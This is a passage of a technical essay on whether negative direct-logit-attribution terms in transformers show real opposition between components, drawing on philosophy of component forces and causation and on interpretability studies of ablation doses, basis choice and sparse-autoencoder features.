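Wilson (2009), in *The Causal Argument Against Component Forces*, agrees with Cartwright's conclusion but not with her argument. Cartwright had ruled out only one way for components and resultant to coexist, with the components as parts of the resultant, and her example concerned the effects of forces and not the forces themselves. Wilson's own argument is about causes:

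1. The resultant force is enough to produce the motion.
2. The component forces together are also enough to produce it.
3. The resultant is a different force from the components.
4. If all of them exist, the motion is therefore caused twice over, which is implausible.

The resultant force and its components cannot both be real, and Wilson keeps the resultant. Newton's second law, as physicists normally state it, refers to a single force, and people also feel a single force, for example when a fairground ride presses them against a wall. One objection is that evenly matched arm wrestlers feel pressure only during the contest, even though the resultant on each hand is zero both before and during it. Wilson answers that other differences, such as potential energy, could explain the feeling.

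Wilson's argument doesn't transfer well to transformers. She considers the possibility that component forces cause the resultant and the resultant causes the motion, which would seem to remove the double causation. She rejects it because a component force acting alone can move a body directly, so it should not need to act through the resultant. A transformer component cannot affect the logits directly, because its output always enters the residual stream and the unembedding reads only the stream. The components' outputs produce the total, and the total produces the logits, so there is no double causation.

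Cartwright's point about effects applies better to transformers. The unembedding acts once on the final state and gives a logit difference of +1. The difference never rises by 3 and then falls by 2, just as the motionless body never moves left and then right. A defender of the artifact view can therefore accept that A and B wrote their vectors, but insist that the analyst, not the network, performed the multiplication that gives +3 and −2.

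Another exchange bears on the freedom to choose v. Alastair Wilson's *Disposition‐manifestations and Reference‐frames* (2009) defends component vectors by changing the frame of reference. In a frame that accelerates along with one component, the body appears to move under the other alone. Jessica Wilson replies that a body can appear to be subject to any force in a suitable frame, so the appearance is no reason to believe the force is real. By the same reasoning, an analyst's ability to write A's contribution as −1 in the artifact view's table is not by itself a reason to take that figure as seriously as +3.

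The dispute is still open. Rowbottom defends component forces on historical and operational grounds. *The Composition of Forces* proposes that a force at any moment either accelerates a body or prevents other forces from doing so. In the small example, this would mean that B stops A from raising the logit difference by the full 3, rather than lowering it by 2.

### When causes have separate shares

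Biologists face a related question: how much of a trait is due to genes, and how much to environment? In *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (1974), the geneticist Richard Lewontin used an example to show when such a question makes sense. If two men lay bricks to build a wall, we can measure their contributions by counting the bricks each one laid. If one man mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, it would be absurd to compare the volume of mortar with the volume of bricks. Causes have separate shares in an individual result only if they are independent of each other.

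Biologists had tried to get around this by dividing up the variation in a population instead of an individual's trait. Lewontin objected that the result depends on which genotypes and environments are common in that population. Giving everyone the same environment can even increase the variation, if outcomes differ more between genotypes in that environment than they usually do. He recommended studying the norm of reaction instead, a table of the outcome for every combination of genotype and environment.

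The philosopher Elliott Sober (1988), in *Apportioning causal responsibility*, starts with a question that makes sense in classical physics, which is whether a particle's acceleration is due more to gravity or to electricity. One law gives the force due to mass and another gives the force due to charge, so we can compare the two. Cartwright would deny that these forces exist side by side, so Sober's example depends on the answer to the earlier dispute.

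A transformer resembles both of Lewontin's walls. In the final sum, components add vectors to a common total, and with the normalization scale fixed, each vector has its own value in logits, so contributions can be counted like the bricks each man lays. But component B's output may depend on what component A wrote, which is more like one man mixing the mortar and the other laying the bricks. Coulomb's law doesn't take the gravitational force as an input, whereas B's weights may act on a residual stream that contains A's vector.

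Lewontin's table can be drawn up for the small example, with A and B in place of genotype and environment.

| A's output | B's output | Logit difference if B ignores A | Logit difference if B responds to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | whatever B computes | +1 | +1 |
| (3, 0) | set to zero | +3 | +3 |
| set to zero | whatever B computes | −2 | 0 |
| set to zero | set to zero | 0 | 0 |

If B's output doesn't depend on A, DLA's figures of +3 and −2 predict every entry in the table. If it does, they fail in the third row, where they predict −2 but the result is 0, and no single number measures how much of the logit difference is due to A. The table's entries are still definite, and moving a vector v between the terms on paper doesn't change them.

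### Parts that can be changed separately

This table provides the best reply to the artifact view. Many descriptions are possible, but those that match parts of the network researchers can change separately give better predictions. In the network where B ignores A, setting A's output to zero lowers the logit difference from +1 to −2, as A's DLA figure of +3 predicts. The split that gives A −1 and B +2 wrongly predicts a rise to +2.

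A defender of the artifact view can answer that −1 also correctly predicts the result of an experiment, in which we replace A's output with (4, 0) instead of zero and the logit difference rises from +1 to +2. The split that gives −1 therefore compares A's output with a different alternative. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (Gevaert and Saeys, 2024) proves a similar, general result for a model's input features: every valid way of writing a function as a sum over groups of features corresponds to some way of removing features from it. Choosing a split then means choosing what counts as removal. That helps the artifact view, because zero is one choice among others, but people can still argue about the choice by asking why anyone would want to know what happens when A outputs (4, 0).

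Requiring parts to be separately changeable also leaves more than one possible set of parts. Researchers can overwrite a neuron, a head, a whole layer, A and B together as one unit, or the portion of the stream that lies along some chosen direction. Each experiment has a definite result, and the network gives no basis for ranking these choices. Yavuz found that two groups of neurons with no members in common can each be enough to change an answer, so a successful experiment may not identify the only part responsible.

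The artifact view cannot explain away the result of a specified experiment. When Wang and colleagues removed both negative name movers from their circuit, its margin for the right name rose, and it would have risen under any notation. Premise 4 is therefore too strong. Even if no split is correct on its own, a claim that B works against X can still be true or false of the network if it states what B consists of and what would replace B's output.

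## The case that opposition is a causal relation between stated alternatives

On a third view, opposition is a causal relation between components, and a negative number in a sum is at most evidence of it. The claim that B opposes A becomes true or false once someone specifies what to change, what to change it to, and what to hold fixed.

### What a claim of opposition has to state

Interventionist theories explain causation by what would happen if somebody changed one thing and left the rest alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* discusses Judea Pearl's and James Woodward's versions. Some philosophers also build the alternatives into the causal claim. *The Metaphysics of Causation*, in the same encyclopedia, describes Jonathan Schaffer's proposal that causal claims have the form "c rather than c* causes e rather than e*". In the small example, B's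 writing (−1, 1) rather than nothing causes a logit difference of +1 rather than +3.

Opposition between two components needs one more step, because B's effect has to depend on A. Let D(a, b) be the logit difference when A writes a and B writes b. B's effect, given what A writes, is

E(a) = D(a, b) − D(a, b*),

where b is what B computes when A writes a, and b* is the stated alternative for B. Now change A's output from a* to a. B opposes A, relative to these alternatives, if E moves in the opposite direction to A's own direct effect.

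With zero as the alternative for both components, A's direct effect on the logit difference rises by 3 when A goes from writing nothing to writing (3, 0). If B responds to A, B's effect goes from 0 to −2, so B opposes A. If B does not respond to A, its effect is −2 in both cases, so it lowers X without opposing A.

B can also oppose A while raising X. Suppose B's effect is +4 when A writes nothing and +2 when A writes (3, 0). DLA would give both components positive contributions in the ordinary run, even though B's effect falls by 2 in response to A, offsetting 2 of the 3 that A adds. A negative sign is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for opposition.

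Interpretability researchers already define a component's contribution relative to stated alternatives. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024), a study of fast approximations to activation patching, defines it as the average effect of patching the component, which requires a set of prompt pairs, a metric and a list of components. The paper then takes the absolute value, which suits a search for important components but discards the sign needed for a claim about opposition.

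A component's measured effect also depends on whether the experimenter freezes the later components (the direct effect) or lets them respond (the total effect). Among the components that the fast approximation wrongly ranked as unimportant, Kramár and colleagues found two with direct effects about 5 and 12 times as large as their total effects.

Heimersheim and Nanda use the names task to show that the choice of reference prompt also matters. Suppose a sentence mentions John, then Mary, then John again. A reference sentence that mentions John, then Mary, then Mary again changes both the correct name and whether that name comes first or second in the opening. One that mentions Mary, then John, then Mary again changes only the correct name. A component that tracks only position would show an effect in the first comparison but not in the second.

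### Putting ablations on a dose axis

An ordinary ablation tests a single alternative value of A's signal, so it can't show how B's effect changes between the original value and that one. B might respond in proportion to the signal, or it might do nothing until the signal fails and then switch on. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest thinking of backup heads, which take over when other heads fail, as part of an OR gate. Ahmad and colleagues argue that the apparent repair is mostly the release of an existing opposition. They tested this by varying the signal gradually.

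In their main task, a model judges whether a statement is true or false. They took true statements from a public collection of about 1,200 facts and made a false partner for each by swapping in another answer of the same type. They measured the model's verdict as the average logit of several spellings of the right word ("true" or "false") minus the same average for the wrong word, and kept only pairs where the model judged both statements correctly. This left 478 to 598 pairs for each of four instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, one each from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families.

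The components in this experiment are single directions, which are smaller than heads or layers. Each is a fixed vector that the network writes to the residual stream, scaled by an activation that depends on the prompt. Most are MLP neurons, and the rest are directions within attention heads or MLP layers. In each model, Ahmad and colleagues found one or two neurons, which they call the core, that account for much of the verdict. Replacing the core's activations with those from the partner statement removed 53% to 57% of the model's margin.

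The dose λ measures how much of the core's true-or-false signal remains. Let a(x) be a core neuron's activation on the statement and a(x′) its activation on the partner, with

m = (a(x) + a(x′))/2 and Δ = a(x′) − a(x).

Setting the activation to any value v then gives the dose

λ(v) = 2(m − v)/Δ.

Suppose the activation is 5 on the true statement and 1 on the false one, so m = 3 and Δ = −4. Leaving the activation at 5 gives a dose of +1, setting it to the midpoint 3 gives 0, and setting it to the false statement's value of 1 gives −1. Setting it to zero gives −1.5, so zero ablation here removes the signal and also pushes the neuron past its value on the false statement.

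Every standard ablation therefore applies a dose, which the experimenter usually doesn't choose. The dose from mean ablation averages near 0 if the reference set has equal numbers of true and false statements, but in one case it reached a size of 5.1. Resampling from the same balanced set gives a dose of about +1 or −1 with equal probability. In GPT-2 small, mean ablation put name mover 9.6 outside the range from −1 to +1 on 40% of prompt pairs, compared with 8% for name mover 9.9.

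### The nested intervention and the affine law

To measure the effect of a later direction r at a given dose, Ahmad and colleagues use one intervention inside another:

1. Run the partner statement with the core set to the mirror-image dose, and record r's activation.
2. Run the original statement with the core set to dose λ, and record the verdict margin.
3. Repeat step 2, but replace r's activation with the one recorded in step 1.
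4. Subtract the margin in step 3 from the margin in step 2.

The result, E(λ), is r's total effect on the verdict at that dose. It is positive if r supports the verdict and negative if r works against it. Ahmad and colleagues propose that within the range of natural activations, from −1 to +1, this effect follows an affine law, which is a straight line that need not pass through zero:

E(λ) = own + γλ.

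The slope γ measures how r's effect depends on the core's signal. A direction with a negative slope is a counterweight, and one with a positive slope is a relay. The "own" term is what r contributes from other sources of information, and it can differ between true and false statements.

The law can distinguish between two explanations that both fit ordinary runs of the small example. Suppose A writes (3, 0) when the prompt contains the instruction and nothing when it doesn't. In one network, B reads A's output and responds in proportion to it. In the other, B reads the instruction directly from the prompt. We apply the nested intervention to the prompt with the instruction.

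| Dose λ | A writes | B's effect if it reads A | B's effect if it reads the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | (3, 0) | −2 | −2 |
| +½ | (2.25, 0) | −1 | −2 |
| 0 | (1.5, 0) | 0 | −2 |
| −1 | (0, 0) | +2 | −2 |

The ordinary run, at λ = +1, gives −2 in both networks. The first network has slope −2 and own = 0, and the second has slope 0 and own = −2. The +2 in the last row occurs because A's values are swapped. B now writes nothing on this prompt and (−1, 1) on the partner, so importing the partner's value would lower the difference by 2.

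If B wrote (−1, 1) on every prompt, the replacement would equal the original, so B would score 0 at every dose. Like activation patching, the method detects only what varies between the two prompts.

### What the experiments found

Ahmad and colleagues tested 81 directions that could read the core's output. They fitted each line at doses of +1, 0 and −1, then checked it at +½ and −½, which the fit had not used. R² in the table below is the share of the variation at those two doses that the lines predict.

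| Model | Directions tested | Reliable slope | Counterweights | Relays | Held-out R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 20 | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0.91 |
| Gemma | 22 | 17 | 14 | 3 | 0.80 |
| Qwen | 16 | 14 | 9 | 5 | 0.90 |
| Mistral | 23 | 19 | 11 | 8 | 0.65 |
| All | 81 | 68 | 52 | 16 | |

Ahmad and colleagues say that these 68 directions follow the law, but a direction only had to have a slope reliably different from zero, which doesn't test whether its response is a straight line. The checks at +½ and −½ are better evidence of shape, and a curve through the original three points predicted those results better than the straight line did. The data therefore show a smooth, roughly proportional response within this range and no sudden switch, but not an exactly linear one. Beyond a full swap, the response levels off for most directions.

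One neuron in layer 27 of Qwen shows how the law divides a negative contribution. The neuron lowers the margin by about 2.9 in the ordinary run, but by only 0.5 when the core is fully swapped. Its fitted slope is −1.16 and its own term is about −1.8, so it would lower the margin even if the core carried no true-or-false signal. Only 39% of its contribution in the ordinary run depends on the core. The median share was also 39% across the 47 directions for which Ahmad and colleagues could calculate one, so the size of a typical direction's contribution would greatly overstate its response to the core.

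In Mistral, a direction in one attention head contributes positively to the verdict in the ordinary run but has a negative slope. It is a counterweight, like the B that raises X by 2 but would otherwise raise it by 4.

### The same test on GPT-2 small

Ahmad and colleagues had themselves chosen the first task and the directions, so they repeated the test on the names task in GPT-2 small, for which Wang and colleagues had already published a circuit. They used name movers 9.6 and 9.9 as the core and measured the ten circuit heads in the two later layers. Seven followed the law, and all seven were counterweights. The copy-suppression head 10.7 had the steepest slope, −0.89, about seven times as steep as the next.

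The seven heads include name mover 10.0, which raises the logit of the correct name. Its slope of −0.05 is small but reliably negative, so it contributes less when the signal from the two earlier name movers is stronger. Direct logit attribution (DLA) would give it the same sign as those heads, although it partly offsets changes in their signal.

Head 11.10, the other negative name mover, did not follow the law at first. Its response to the core fell and then rose. Ahmad and colleagues traced this to head 10.7, which sits between the core and head 11.10 and was free to respond. When they set the doses of both 10.7 and the core, the response of 11.10 became nearly straight and its slope almost quadrupled. How strongly 11.10 opposes the name movers therefore depends on whether 10.7 can respond.

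### Whether the coupling is in the network or in the method

The slope might exist only because of the doses and the nested replacement, so Ahmad and colleagues tried to predict the slopes from the weights alone, without running any prompts. For each later direction, they measured how closely the vector the core writes aligns with the vectors the direction uses to read the residual stream. They compared this alignment with that of 2,000 randomly chosen readers in the same layer.

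Slopes tended to be steeper, whether positive or negative, when the alignment was better. The Spearman correlation, which compares two rankings and equals 1 when they agree perfectly, was between 0.55 and 0.82 in the four models. The weights were fixed before anyone chose a dose, so this is good evidence that the slopes reflect how the network is wired. As a control, Ahmad and colleagues examined 16 directions too early in the network to read the core. One of these, a Qwen neuron, aligned with the core unusually well but showed almost no slope, as expected from its position.

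Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge the prediction's limits. Alignment ranks the slopes but doesn't give their values, and it doesn't indicate whether a direction is a counterweight or a relay. In the small example, it could show that B reads what A writes, but not whether B works for or against X. Any claim of opposition depends on the sign, which still has to come from an intervention.

Alignment predicts the size of a direction's contribution in the ordinary run about as well as it predicts the slope, with correlations between 0.68 and 0.86. This is hard to avoid because that contribution equals own + γ. When Ahmad and colleagues fitted the slopes without the ordinary run, the correlations with alignment were still between 0.43 and 0.83. They therefore claim only that the weights predict the coupling's strength, not that the weights encode the slope separately from the rest of the contribution.

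Other checks suggest that the coupling doesn't depend on one procedure. The same directions responded when the researchers disturbed the verdict with a learned change to the network instead of their dose method. They also found the coupling in the original versions of the four models, before they were trained to follow instructions. Rescaling by the final normalization explained at most 4.5% of the change in the three neurons they checked.

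The sample can't show how common counterweights are. Ahmad and colleagues chose directions that strongly promote or suppress words about truth and falsity, so the ratio of 52 counterweights to 16 relays applies only to directions with readable vocabulary. They studied only one task besides the names task, and it had one answer word. They also don't rule out components that have almost no coupling in the ordinary run but actually switch on after an ablation.

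They also warn that their own tool may create artifacts, as they believe ablation has. They compare it to the net in physicist Arthur Eddington's story about a man who studies sea life with a coarse net and concludes that no small creatures exist. The warning applies particularly to the straight line, because their method looks for a response along one axis that they defined in advance.

### Why a relative claim need not be subjective

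Someone has to choose the dose, the partner prompt and the measure of the output, but the result is still a matter of fact. Similarly, a house can be worth more than it was last year and less than it was the year before, and both comparisons are facts even though someone had to pick the years.

The philosopher Christopher Hitchcock makes a similar point about causation in general in *Of Humean Bondage*. He questions the idea that there is always an objective fact about whether "the causal relation" holds between two events. He objects to the word "the" rather than the word "objective", because events can be connected in many ways. For example, birth control pills can cause blood clots, but they also prevent pregnancy, which can itself cause clots. The pills' direct effect and their overall effect are both facts, and neither is the only correct answer to whether the pills cause clots. Similarly,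 A can have a direct effect of +3 and a total effect of +1.

*Graded Causation and Defaults* (2013) distinguishes judgments of actual causation from claims about causal structure. Judgments of actual causation single out particular events as the causes of an outcome, and they may vary with what people consider normal. Causal structure, which the equations of a causal model represent, is objective. Blaming head 10.7 for a wrong name may well be a judgment of actual causation, but the logit difference that would result if the head wrote something else depends on causal structure. Researchers can run a transformer's equations with any value they like, whereas doctors have to infer the causal structure of a disease from limited evidence.

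A claim of opposition can also depend less on the chosen alternative than a component's contribution does. In the network where B responds to A in proportion, A's output of (3, 0) directly contributes +3 compared with writing nothing, but −1 compared with (4, 0). B opposes A in both comparisons, since each extra unit from A lowers B's effect by two thirds of a unit. The comparisons agree on this because B's response is linear, but they could disagree where a response bends, as head 11.10's does when 10.7 is free.

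### What an artifact theorist can still press

Naming an alternative doesn't always determine the answer, because the alternative may be a class of cases. *Causation and contrast classes* argues that a causal claim of this kind is well defined only if all the alternatives in the class are related to the effect in the required way, or none are. In the small example, a class that contains both nothing and (4, 0) gives no single answer about A. Resampling from a set of true and false statements creates the same difficulty, because some replacements change almost nothing and others reverse the signal. The average effect is still a definite number, but it may not describe any individual comparison.

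An artifact theorist can also question the choice of causal model. *Actual causation and the art of modeling* (2011) stresses that causality is relative to a model, so anyone who uses a model has to justify it. *Causes and Explanations* concedes that the choice of model is ultimately subjective and that the level of detail can change which events count as causes. It offers no general theory of how to choose the variables.

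A transformer's full set of equations doesn't determine which parts to name as variables. If an analyst treats A and B as one component, the model no longer includes the claim that B opposes A, but anyone who separates them again can test that claim and get the same result as before.

The experiments involve such choices. In the three models with two core neurons, Ahmad and colleagues could have changed the dose of either neuron alone. At low doses, changing both moved the later directions by more than the sum of their separate effects, so the strength of the opposition to "the core" depends on which neurons the core includes. On the names task, they report that seven of the ten later heads pass the test, but that all ten pass with the reference values from their true-or-false experiments.

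## How the choice of parts and directions changes the split

Splitting a logit difference requires choosing the parts, just as Ahmad and colleagues had to choose which neurons made up the core. The parts may be whole components, groups or pieces of components, or directions in the residual stream.

The axes of the residual stream are arbitrary, since one could rotate them all and the network would compute the same thing. Such a rotation leaves every component's contribution under direct logit attribution (DLA) unchanged, so the choice of axes doesn't make those contributions arbitrary. But if an analyst divides the final state into directions instead of components, the terms depend on which directions the analyst chooses.

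### Rotating the whole residual stream

Take a rotation matrix Q, which satisfies QᵀQ = I, where Qᵀ is Q with its rows and columns swapped and I is the matrix that changes nothing. Now rewrite the network as follows:

- Multiply the embedding and everything that components write by Q, so that c becomes Qc and the stream s becomes Qs.
- Replace every matrix W that reads the stream with WQᵀ. The unembedding is one of these matrices, so the readout direction u becomes Qu.

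A component that used to compute Ws now computes (WQᵀ)(Qs) = Ws, which is the same thing. All attention weights and neuron activations therefore stay as they were. With the scale σ fixed, a component's contribution becomes

(Qu)·(Qc)/σ = uᵀQᵀQc/σ = u·c/σ.

Rotating the small example by 45 degrees changes all the vectors and none of the contributions.

| | Before | After | Product with u, before and after |
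|---|---|---|---|
| Readout direction u | (1, −1) | (1.41, 0) | |
| Component A writes | (3, 0) | (2.12, 2.12) | +3 |
| Component B writes | (−1, 1) | (−1.41, 0) | −2 |
| Final state | (2, 1) | (0.71, 2.12) | +1 |

Normalization limits which changes of axes leave the network's output unchanged. Without it, any invertible matrix could replace Q, even one that stretches some axes, as long as the reading matrices undo the change. The four models that Ahmad and colleagues used for their true-or-false task divide the stream by its root mean square, σ, which is proportional to the stream's length. In these models, only rotations and reflections leave σ unchanged, because they are the only changes of axes that preserve length.

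GPT-2's normalization also subtracts the average of the vector's entries. This singles out the direction in which all entries are equal, and most rotations move that direction. An analyst can subtract the average in advance from everything the components write, so the normalization no longer needs to. Learned gains, which multiply the entries one by one, also depend on the axes, but the analyst can fold them into the matrices that read the normalized stream. With both adjustments, the proof also holds for GPT-2. The figures of +3 for A and −2 for B don't depend on the choice of axes, though they may be open to other objections.

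### Splitting the final state into directions

The result is different when the parts are directions and not components. Choose perpendicular directions d1, d2, … of length 1, as many as the stream has dimensions. Such a set is an orthonormal basis. The logit difference is then

u·s = (u·d1)(s·d1) + (u·d2)(s·d2) + …

The final state (2, 1) gives these terms in three different bases:

| Directions | Terms | Total |
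|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 2 and −1 | 1 |
| (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71) | 0 and 1 | 1 |
| (0.81, 0.58) and (−0.58, 0.81) | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 |

Along the original axes, the two contributions oppose each other. If the axes are rotated by 45 degrees, one direction accounts for the whole difference, and if they are rotated by about 36 degrees, the two directions contribute equally. The state, the readout direction and the output are the same in all three rows.

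For any number of dimensions n, some orthonormal basis makes all the terms equal. The term for a direction d is dᵀMd, where M = usᵀ, so the terms in a given basis are the diagonal entries of M in that basis. Their sum, the trace of M, is u·s in every orthonormal basis. If the terms are not all equal, one is above the average and another is below it. Rotating those two directions by 90 degrees within their plane swaps their terms, so at some angle along the way one of the terms equals the average. We can then fix that direction and repeat the step with the others, whose terms still have the same average. After at most n − 1 steps, all n terms equal u·s/n.

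GPT-2 small's stream has 768 dimensions. For a Mary and John sentence with a logit difference of 3.56, the average that Wang and colleagues found, some basis gives 768 terms of about 0.005 each, all in favor of the right name. That basis depends on the state, so the next sentence would usually need a different one. A single basis can be used for all prompts if it has an axis along u, as in the table's middle row. The whole difference then always falls on that axis. But this works for only one pair of tokens, because a different pair has a different readout direction.

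Perpendicular directions also limit the negative terms in a split, which total at most (|u||s| − u·s)/2 in absolute value, where |u| and |s| are lengths. This is because the symmetric part of M has at most one negative eigenvalue, whose absolute value is that limit. In the example the limit is about 1.08, so the −1 in the table is close to it.

Without the requirement that directions be perpendicular, there is no limit. Take (1, 0) and (1, 0.01), which point almost the same way:

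(2, 1) = −98 × (1, 0) + 100 × (1, 0.01).

The two terms contribute −98 and +99 when multiplied by u, and both contributions grow in magnitude as the directions get closer together. Large contributions of opposite sign from nearly parallel directions may therefore reflect only how close the directions are.

### Merging and dividing components

Components have a similar problem, since an analyst can merge or divide them. The supporting mass is the sum of all positive contributions, and the opposing mass is the absolute value of the sum of all negative ones. Any exact split must preserve the net, which is the supporting mass minus the opposing mass. If A and B are heads in the same layer, counting by layer removes their opposition. Ferrando and colleagues' formula, which splits a head by source position, can add opposition. If A's +3 consists of +5 from one earlier token and −2 from another,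 splitting A adds 2 to both masses.

| Parts | Contributions | Supporting mass | Opposing mass | Opposing mass relative to the net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole layer | +1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Heads A and B | +3, −2 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| A's two source tokens, and B | +5, −2, −2 | 5 | 4 | 4 |

Merging two parts with opposite signs reduces both the supporting and the opposing mass by the size of the smaller contribution, while merging parts with the same sign changes neither. Dividing the parts more finely can therefore increase the opposing mass but never reduce it, so a figure for opposition means little without stating how finely the parts were divided.

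*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) divides the model very coarsely, into whole layers. It compares the vectors that layers add to the stream by their cosine, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they point opposite ways. In several open models, the vectors from adjacent layers had an average cosine of about −0.2 over about 100,000 tokens of Wikipedia text. Vectors from layers further apart were mostly perpendicular or positively aligned. GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models didn't show the effect.

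Two vectors can have a negative cosine and still contribute to a logit difference with the same sign. In the small example, (3, 2) and (−2, −3) have a cosine of −0.92, but each has a dot product of +1 with u. They cancel mostly in a direction that doesn't affect the choice between X and Y.

The cosine also depends on how one measures it. *Closed Gates Leak* (2026) reports that the average became less negative in six of ten models when it covered the middle half of the layers, which includes late pairs that don't cancel. A few entries with very large values can dominate a cosine, so the paper adds a controlled version that sets the five largest entries to zero and subtracts each layer's average contribution. Subtracting the average doesn't depend on the choice of axes, but zeroing five entries does, because a rotation would generally spread the large values over many entries.

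### How much opposing mass eighteen models contain

The most extensive count of opposed contributions, in Oskin's *Through the Looking Glass* (2026), uses very fine parts. It finds that, across 18 models, the mass opposing the predicted token is a median of seven times the mass carrying it. Ahmad and colleagues cite this finding in wording close to that of Oskin's abstract. Read literally, the finding would mean that these components together push strongly against the token the model is about to predict.

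In the body of the paper, Oskin instead states that the opposing mass is seven times the *net*. The supporting mass is then eight times the net, so the opposing mass is about seven eighths of the supporting mass. In the paper's main model, which has GPT-2 small's architecture, the opposing mass is 20 times the net, or 95% of the supporting mass.

The parts are single MLP neurons and single attention channels. A channel is one of the numbers that a head computes before its output matrix turns them into a vector, and GPT-2 small has 64 of them per head. The smallest models have 46,080 parts and the largest have 630,784, excluding embeddings. The score is the logit of the model's top prediction minus the average logit of the whole vocabulary, and Oskin used only predictions with a probability of at least 30%. Oskin trained six of the models, and the other twelve came from other developers and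 had between 124 million and 7 billion parameters.

A large ratio is unsurprising with so many parts. If 46,080 contributions of equal size had random signs, the opposing mass would be about 23,000 and the net would usually be around 200, giving a ratio of more than 100. Real contributions differ greatly in size, so the comparison is rough, but it shows that a ratio of 7 or 20 is not evidence that contributions systematically oppose the prediction.

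The cancellation also affects how many components a prediction appears to need. Oskin ranked the parts by contribution and asked how many it takes to reach 90% of the total, for three definitions of the total. These are the medians over 115 predictions of the main model:

| Total | Parts needed to reach 90% |
|---|---|
| The net | 53 |
| The supporting mass | 11,974 |
| The supporting and opposing mass together | 23,971 |

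Oskin argues that the net is the right total and that the rest is mostly the network carrying information between layers and keeping it organized. The number 53 can mislead, though, because the top 53 parts reach 90% of the net before any negative contributions are subtracted. Thousands of smaller positive terms remain, and the negative terms offset nearly all of them. To show that the top parts matter, Oskin compared removing them with removing the same number at random. Removing a few dozen or more of the top parts usually changed the prediction, while removing random ones rarely did.

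Oskin also tested whether the opposing mass targets particular tokens, and found that it does not single out the token that lost. He collected 100 pairs of positions per model that share their last four tokens but lead to different confident predictions. At the position where a token X lost, he divided the opposing mass on X by the supporting mass. In GPT-2 the ratio was 0.86 for X, 0.88 for another token that was only a candidate, and 1.01 for a random token. The opposing mass was also no more concentrated than chance would produce. In GPT-2, 24% of the parts accounted for 90% of it, compared with 23% when Oskin shuffled the signs of the contributions.

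This seems to conflict with the copy-suppression work, which found a head in the same GPT-2 that lowers the logits of particular tokens, but Oskin's test could miss such a head. His parts are channels, and a head's suppression may be spread so thinly over its 64 channels that none stands out. His pairs were also not selected for cases where the model is about to copy a word. The test is good evidence that most of the opposing mass is not aimed at a rival answer, but only weak evidence against a few heads suppressing particular tokens.

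Splitting heads into channels raises a further difficulty. Oskin describes neurons and channels as the basis that a transformer actually has. This is right for neurons, because the non-linear function acts on each neuron's number separately, so mixing the numbers first would change the result. In a standard attention head, there is no such function between the value matrix V, which produces the channels, and the output matrix O. For any rotation R of the channels,

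(ORᵀ)(RV) = OV,

so the head writes exactly the same vector while its channels make different contributions. By the earlier argument about equal terms, some rotation makes all 64 of them equal on a given prompt. The difficulty affects only part of Oskin's total. About a fifth of the parts in the GPT-2-sized models are channels, and in his test of losing tokens the channels carried opposing mass in proportion to their number.

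### Parts learned by training another model

Many researchers doubt that heads and neurons are the right parts, so they learn parts from data instead. The best-known method is the sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to approximate each activation vector as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each direction is a feature, and its weight, called its activation, depends on the prompt. A feature with activation f and direction d contributes f(u·d)/σ to the logit difference. Adding a constant and a term for the approximation error makes the split exact. The dictionary usually has many more directions than the stream has dimensions, so the directions can't all be perpendicular, and there are infinitely many exact ways to write a state as a combination of them.

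Leask, Bussmann and colleagues argued in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) that training does not single out one natural dictionary. When they moved features from a larger dictionary into a smaller one, some added information that the smaller one had missed, so the smaller dictionary was incomplete. They also trained a second autoencoder on the features and found that many break down further. A feature for Einstein, for example, split into features for scientists, Germany and famous people. If the Einstein feature contributes +1 to some logit difference, its three pieces might contribute +2, +1 and −2, so splitting it would introduce opposing contributions.

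Even dictionaries of the same size differ. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), Paulo and Belrose changed only the random seed that sets the autoencoder's starting weights. For an MLP layer of Llama 3 8B and a dictionary of about 131,000 features, only 30% of the features were shared between seeds. The language model was the same, so the differences came from the method. Paulo and Belrose conclude that the features are best seen as a useful way to divide the activations, not as a list of what the model truly uses.

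One can also divide the readout direction instead of the state. In *Sparse Readout Prism*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained a sparse autoencoder on the columns of the unembedding, so that each token's column becomes a combination of shared features. On the prompt "The programmer reproduced the crash and filed a", the model Qwen3.5-2B scores "bug" 20.37 higher than "insect". The features contribute +20.43 to this difference, and the residual contributes −0.06. The leading features concern software defects.

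The total is exact by construction because the residual is defined as whatever the features miss, so it doesn't measure how good the features are. Before adding the residual, He and colleagues recovered the right sign and came within half of the true value for 72% to 81% of the logit differences they tested, 9 to 17 percentage points more than the best of six simpler methods. Using eight features per sense, they also identified the intended sense of an ambiguous word with 90% accuracy in Qwen3.5-2B, compared with 41% when they selected the features using shuffled labels.

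These results show that the features carry information about meaning, but they don't rule out other features that could do the same. He et al. note that other dictionary-learning methods give the same form of split. In the small example, writing u as (1, 0) + (0, −1) gives terms of 2 and −1, while writing it as (0.5, −1) + (0.5, 0) gives terms of 0 and 1.

A more radical approach divides the network's weights. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) write each weight matrix as a sum of pieces, each of which reads one direction and writes one direction. If piece k reads vₖ and writes wₖ, applying the matrix to an input x gives the sum of the vectors wₖ(vₖ·x), so each piece has a contribution, as a head or neuron does. In a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, they found that the pieces of attention layers typically span several heads.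 If these pieces match the network's computations, a table that lists one contribution per head adds together parts of different computations and splits single computations across several rows.

Ahmad and colleagues divided the same outputs in two exact ways, each using a different set of directions. One division is by neuron or channel, and the other is by singular vectors, which can be calculated from the weights.

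### Directions that overlap

Learned directions often overlap. When they do, each direction's share may depend on which one the analyst measures first. For the directions (1, 0) and (1, 1) in the small example, one natural rule gives the direction measured first all of the state that lies along it and leaves the rest to the second.

| Order | Share of (1, 0) | Share of (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) first | 2 | −1 |
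| (1, 1) first | 1 | 0 |

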